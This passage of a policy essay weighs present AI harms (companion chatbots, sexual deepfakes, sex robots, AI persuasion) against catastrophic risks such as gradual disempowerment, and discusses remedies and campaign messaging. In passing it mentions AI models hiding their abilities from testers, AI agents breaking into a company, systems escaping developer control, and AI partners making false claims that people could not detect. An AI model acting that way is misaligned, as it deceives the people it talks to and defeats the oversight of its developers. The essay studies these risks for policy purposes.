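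When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but someone may talk to a companion every day, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The experiments also had people talk to strangers. People might trust a companion more, or they might be annoyed when it brings up immigration policy.

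The experiments didn't measure votes either, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research by Lin and colleagues in which AI shifted voters' preferences. Even a lasting change of 1.9 points on an opinion scale would not necessarily shift 1.9 per cent of the vote, because many people can move slightly without switching parties.

The last two steps depend on competition. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster. The winners can then spend their profits on influencing politicians and the public, which helps them replace more people with AI. This is plausible, but it could happen without AI companions, because companies would face the same pressure even if nobody befriended a chatbot. Strict rules on AI companions would therefore prevent only a small part of the process that leads to gradual disempowerment.

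### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He points out that new technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI differently and at different speeds, which would make a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

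Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people who resist will lose out to those who don't. A government with AI police might also have little to fear from a revolt. The Luddites fit both accounts, since they fought back but the machines spread anyway.

Recent laws on companion chatbots show that people still react when a technology harms children. It is less clear that they would react to a change that made them richer. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people keep a comfortable income, perhaps from government payments, while AI makes more and more of the decisions. By the time they wanted something the system didn't provide, they might have no way to demand it.

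### AI partners, relationships and birth rates

AI partners could also change society without affecting anyone's politics. Some people in the effective altruism movement expect unregulated AI partners to erode human relationships and shrink the population, doing about as much damage as unregulated social media. They also think widespread addiction to technology makes it harder for a society to settle big questions, such as whether to build superhuman AI.

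Others reply that the harm from social media is uncertain and looks small next to that from neglected diseases. Someone who worries about AI partners may still doubt that companies would use them to manipulate people, because a subscription business needs its customers' trust. That is less reassuring after the persuasion experiments, in which people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making false claims, so a company could mislead its customers and keep their trust.

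The effect on birth rates is hard to estimate. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 7 per cent of single young adults were open to having an AI romantic partner. If all of them found one and had no children as a result, births among single young adults would fall by 7 per cent, assuming they would otherwise have had as many children as the rest. Some would have stayed childless anyway, which would make the fall smaller, but better AI partners might attract more people.

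A fall of that size would matter, but governments would have decades to notice and respond. Birth rates were also falling in many countries long before AI companions existed, so it would be hard to tell how much of any further fall they caused. People with person-affecting views would add that nobody is worse off for never being conceived. Lower birth rates are therefore a weak reason to treat AI partners as a catastrophic risk, though loneliness among people already alive could still justify regulating them.

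### Several smaller disasters at once

Present harms might also lead to catastrophe by weakening society until it can't survive a shock. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "accumulative" risk and contrasts it with "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster.

Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. People might have coped with any one of these problems, but not with all of them together.

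Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But those connections also helped scientists around the world share data and develop vaccines within a year. Her scenario is more convincing as an account of a terrible crisis than of an irreversible one. It is also hard to test, because almost any problem could contribute to a collapse. She wants researchers to look for warning signs and critical thresholds, but hasn't yet identified those thresholds.

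In Kasirzadeh's scenario, some present harms are more relevant to catastrophe than others. Sex robots play no part in it. Deepfakes matter because they stop people from agreeing on what is true, which is a different problem from the humiliation that a sexual deepfake causes. Someone who cared about present harms only as a route to catastrophe would still have little reason to help a woman shown in a sexual deepfake.

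### Which remedies help with both?

Baum (2016) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people didn't have to choose between addressing the risks of current AI and those of superintelligence, because some actions would help with both. He wanted researchers to put benefits to society ahead of technical progress for its own sake, study how to prevent harmful side effects, and work more closely with governments. A drone that kills civilians while hunting terrorists and a superintelligent stock trader that attacks people would both harm others while pursuing a different goal.

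Trippenbach and colleagues give a more specific list of measures that lawmakers might adopt in response to suicides linked to chatbots but could also use against catastrophic risk, including safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. The table compares some remedies that help with both kinds of harm with others that mostly help with one.

| Remedy | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic risk |
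|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Find chatbots that encourage suicide | Find models that give expert help with weapons |
| Independent audits | Check how companies protect children | Check whether companies follow their safety plans |
| Incident reporting | Reveals repeated failures | Reveals near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in |
| Liability | Compensates victims and encourages care | Encourages care, but nobody could pay for extinction |
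| Ban on sexual deepfakes | Protects the people shown | None |
| Protection against theft of advanced models | Little | Makes misuse by criminals or hostile states harder |

Even the shared remedies need separate work. Someone testing a companion app needs to understand teenagers in distress, while someone testing for loss of control needs to know how a model might hide its abilities. A law on one doesn't automatically cover the other, as California's audit rules show. The legal power to inspect a company and demand its records can be used for both.

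Some dangers need remedies outside the AI industry. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that gradual loss of control is not caused by any single AI system. Much of the remedy would therefore be to manage how AI enters society and make sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. Testing each model separately would miss the problem, because every model might do exactly what its owner asked.

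The two camps can support the same remedy without settling their dispute. In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the camps seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreeing on what to do while disagreeing about why. For example, a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction could both support independent audits.

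Such an agreement can get a law passed, but it won't settle how to use the law. If the state can afford only ten auditors, the parent will want them to examine companion apps and the researcher will want them to examine the most advanced models. The agreement also doesn't help with a ban on sexual deepfakes, because the ban doesn't address the researcher's concerns. The two sides could still bargain by supporting each other's bills.

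### If only present harms count

A government that dealt only with present harms, meaning those that already have victims, would not start work on loss of control over AI until people had begun to lose that control.

Waiting to act until people have been harmed can be reasonable when a government can correct its mistakes. The EU banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes about seven months after Grok's images spread widely on X. The ban came too late for many women but can still protect others. A law passed seven months after people permanently lost control of AI would protect nobody.

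Preparation is also slow. Illinois will require its first independent audits of large AI developers in 2028, more than four years after leading experts signed the statement on extinction. Inspectors then have to learn which tests work, and countries may need years to agree on how to check each other's compliance. If governments wait for clear proof of danger, they may not have enough time to prepare.

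Gradual disempowerment might happen without a clear warning. One agency could study unemployment, another chatbots and another surveillance, and each might reasonably conclude that its problem was manageable. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". Somebody has to look at the combined effect of these problems on how much influence people still have.

The loss from addressing only present harms could be anywhere from zero to enormous, depending on how likely a catastrophe is and whether early work can prevent it.

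### If only catastrophe counts

The losses from the opposite policy are smaller but much more certain. A woman who found a sexual deepfake of herself would have no legal right to make a website remove it within 48 hours. Millions of people could need that right, judging by how many say they have been victims of sexual deepfakes. Parents in California couldn't use the state's companion law to sue a company whose chatbot harmed their child.

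Governments that ignored present harms would also lose the chance to practise managing AI. When leading experts called for action on extinction in May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan asked in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it wouldn't deal with the harms AI already causes. They wanted institutions that could reduce present risks and adapt to new ones. Narayanan has since dropped his claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but this argument doesn't depend on that claim.

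New York will provide a partial test, since the attorney general's AI unit will enforce laws on both kinds of harm. Lawyers who learn how to get honest records from a company in a chatbot case could use that skill when they investigate a dangerous model. Practice with present harms is useful preparation, but it can't replace work on the most advanced systems, because removing images doesn't teach anyone how to contain an AI agent that is trying to escape.

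Lazar and colleagues also assumed that runaway AI would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee. In 2023, that was a reasonable argument for putting present harms first, but it is weaker now that AI agents have broken into a real company and AI companies have paused some of their own training.

Their warning about power has held up better. They argued that the greatest dangers of technology usually come from the people who control it, and that rules proposed by industry leaders could strengthen those leaders' position. A policy aimed only at rogue AI might leave a handful of companies in charge of the most powerful systems. That would make it easier for a small group to seize power, which is itself one way a catastrophe could happen.

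Public trust may suffer too. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 42 per cent of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. A government would probably struggle to persuade people to accept costly limits on AI to prevent a future disaster if it did nothing about deepfakes in their children's schools. No study seems to have tested this directly.

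Avoiding these losses would cost fairly little. Because spending on any one harm has diminishing returns, even a funder who gives catastrophe much more weight should usually expect society to spend something on present harms.

### Using one harm to win support for the other

Campaigners could try to win support for reducing catastrophic risk by appealing to harms people already care about. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to test which messages might work. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

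Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the person most likely to take action, such as signing a petition, and which would make them least likely. Each person saw a typical message about three times. Unlike an ordinary rating scale, this method forces people to choose between messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and did poorly in every age group, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children, then push for measures that also reduce catastrophic risk.

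The test measured which messages people preferred, not what they did afterwards. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the problem to politics. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its average, as happened with mental health. None of the themes was sexual, so the results can't show whether outrage about sex robots or deepfakes would win more support than worries about jobs.

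Public outrage over sex robots could be powerful. News outlets have an incentive to report the most shocking products, such as child-like robots or machines that scream when their owners hurt them. If the public came to see AI developers as makers and sellers of digital sex slaves, talented researchers might leave for more respectable work. Investors and suppliers might then avoid the companies, and politicians would find it easier to pass strict laws. A strong enough backlash could slow AI development even if most of the people involved had never thought about extinction.

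But moral stigma is hard to confine to its intended targets. It would probably drive out the researchers who care most about other people's opinions, including many who work on safety, and leave the field to those who care least. It could also hold back useful medical research while companies abroad carried on. Jedlička imagines people whose livelihoods depend on AI forming one bloc, and people who have lost jobs or independence to it forming a resistance movement that defines itself against that bloc. If AI divided politics this way, the two sides might find it harder to agree even on basic safety tests.

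A public outcry can also lead to rules that do little to prevent catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that politicians will stop at symbolic bans or age limits on chatbots, and that companies will dismiss the subject as a moral panic. The laws passed so far partly support the first worry. Concern about children led to many rules on companion chatbots, but there is little sign that those rules made it easier to pass stricter laws on advanced models.

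Campaigners also risk their credibility. Suppose a group talks only about protecting children while its private aim is to stop superintelligence. If journalists found out, parents could reasonably feel used, and the next warning about extinction would be easier to dismiss. The group could avoid this by stating both aims and supporting only measures that would be worth having for the children's sake alone.

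Independent tests of companion chatbots could meet that standard, particularly if the same law let inspectors examine other AI models. A ban on sex robots would not, because nobody has shown that it would protect women, and training customs officers to recognise sex robots would not help them stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control.
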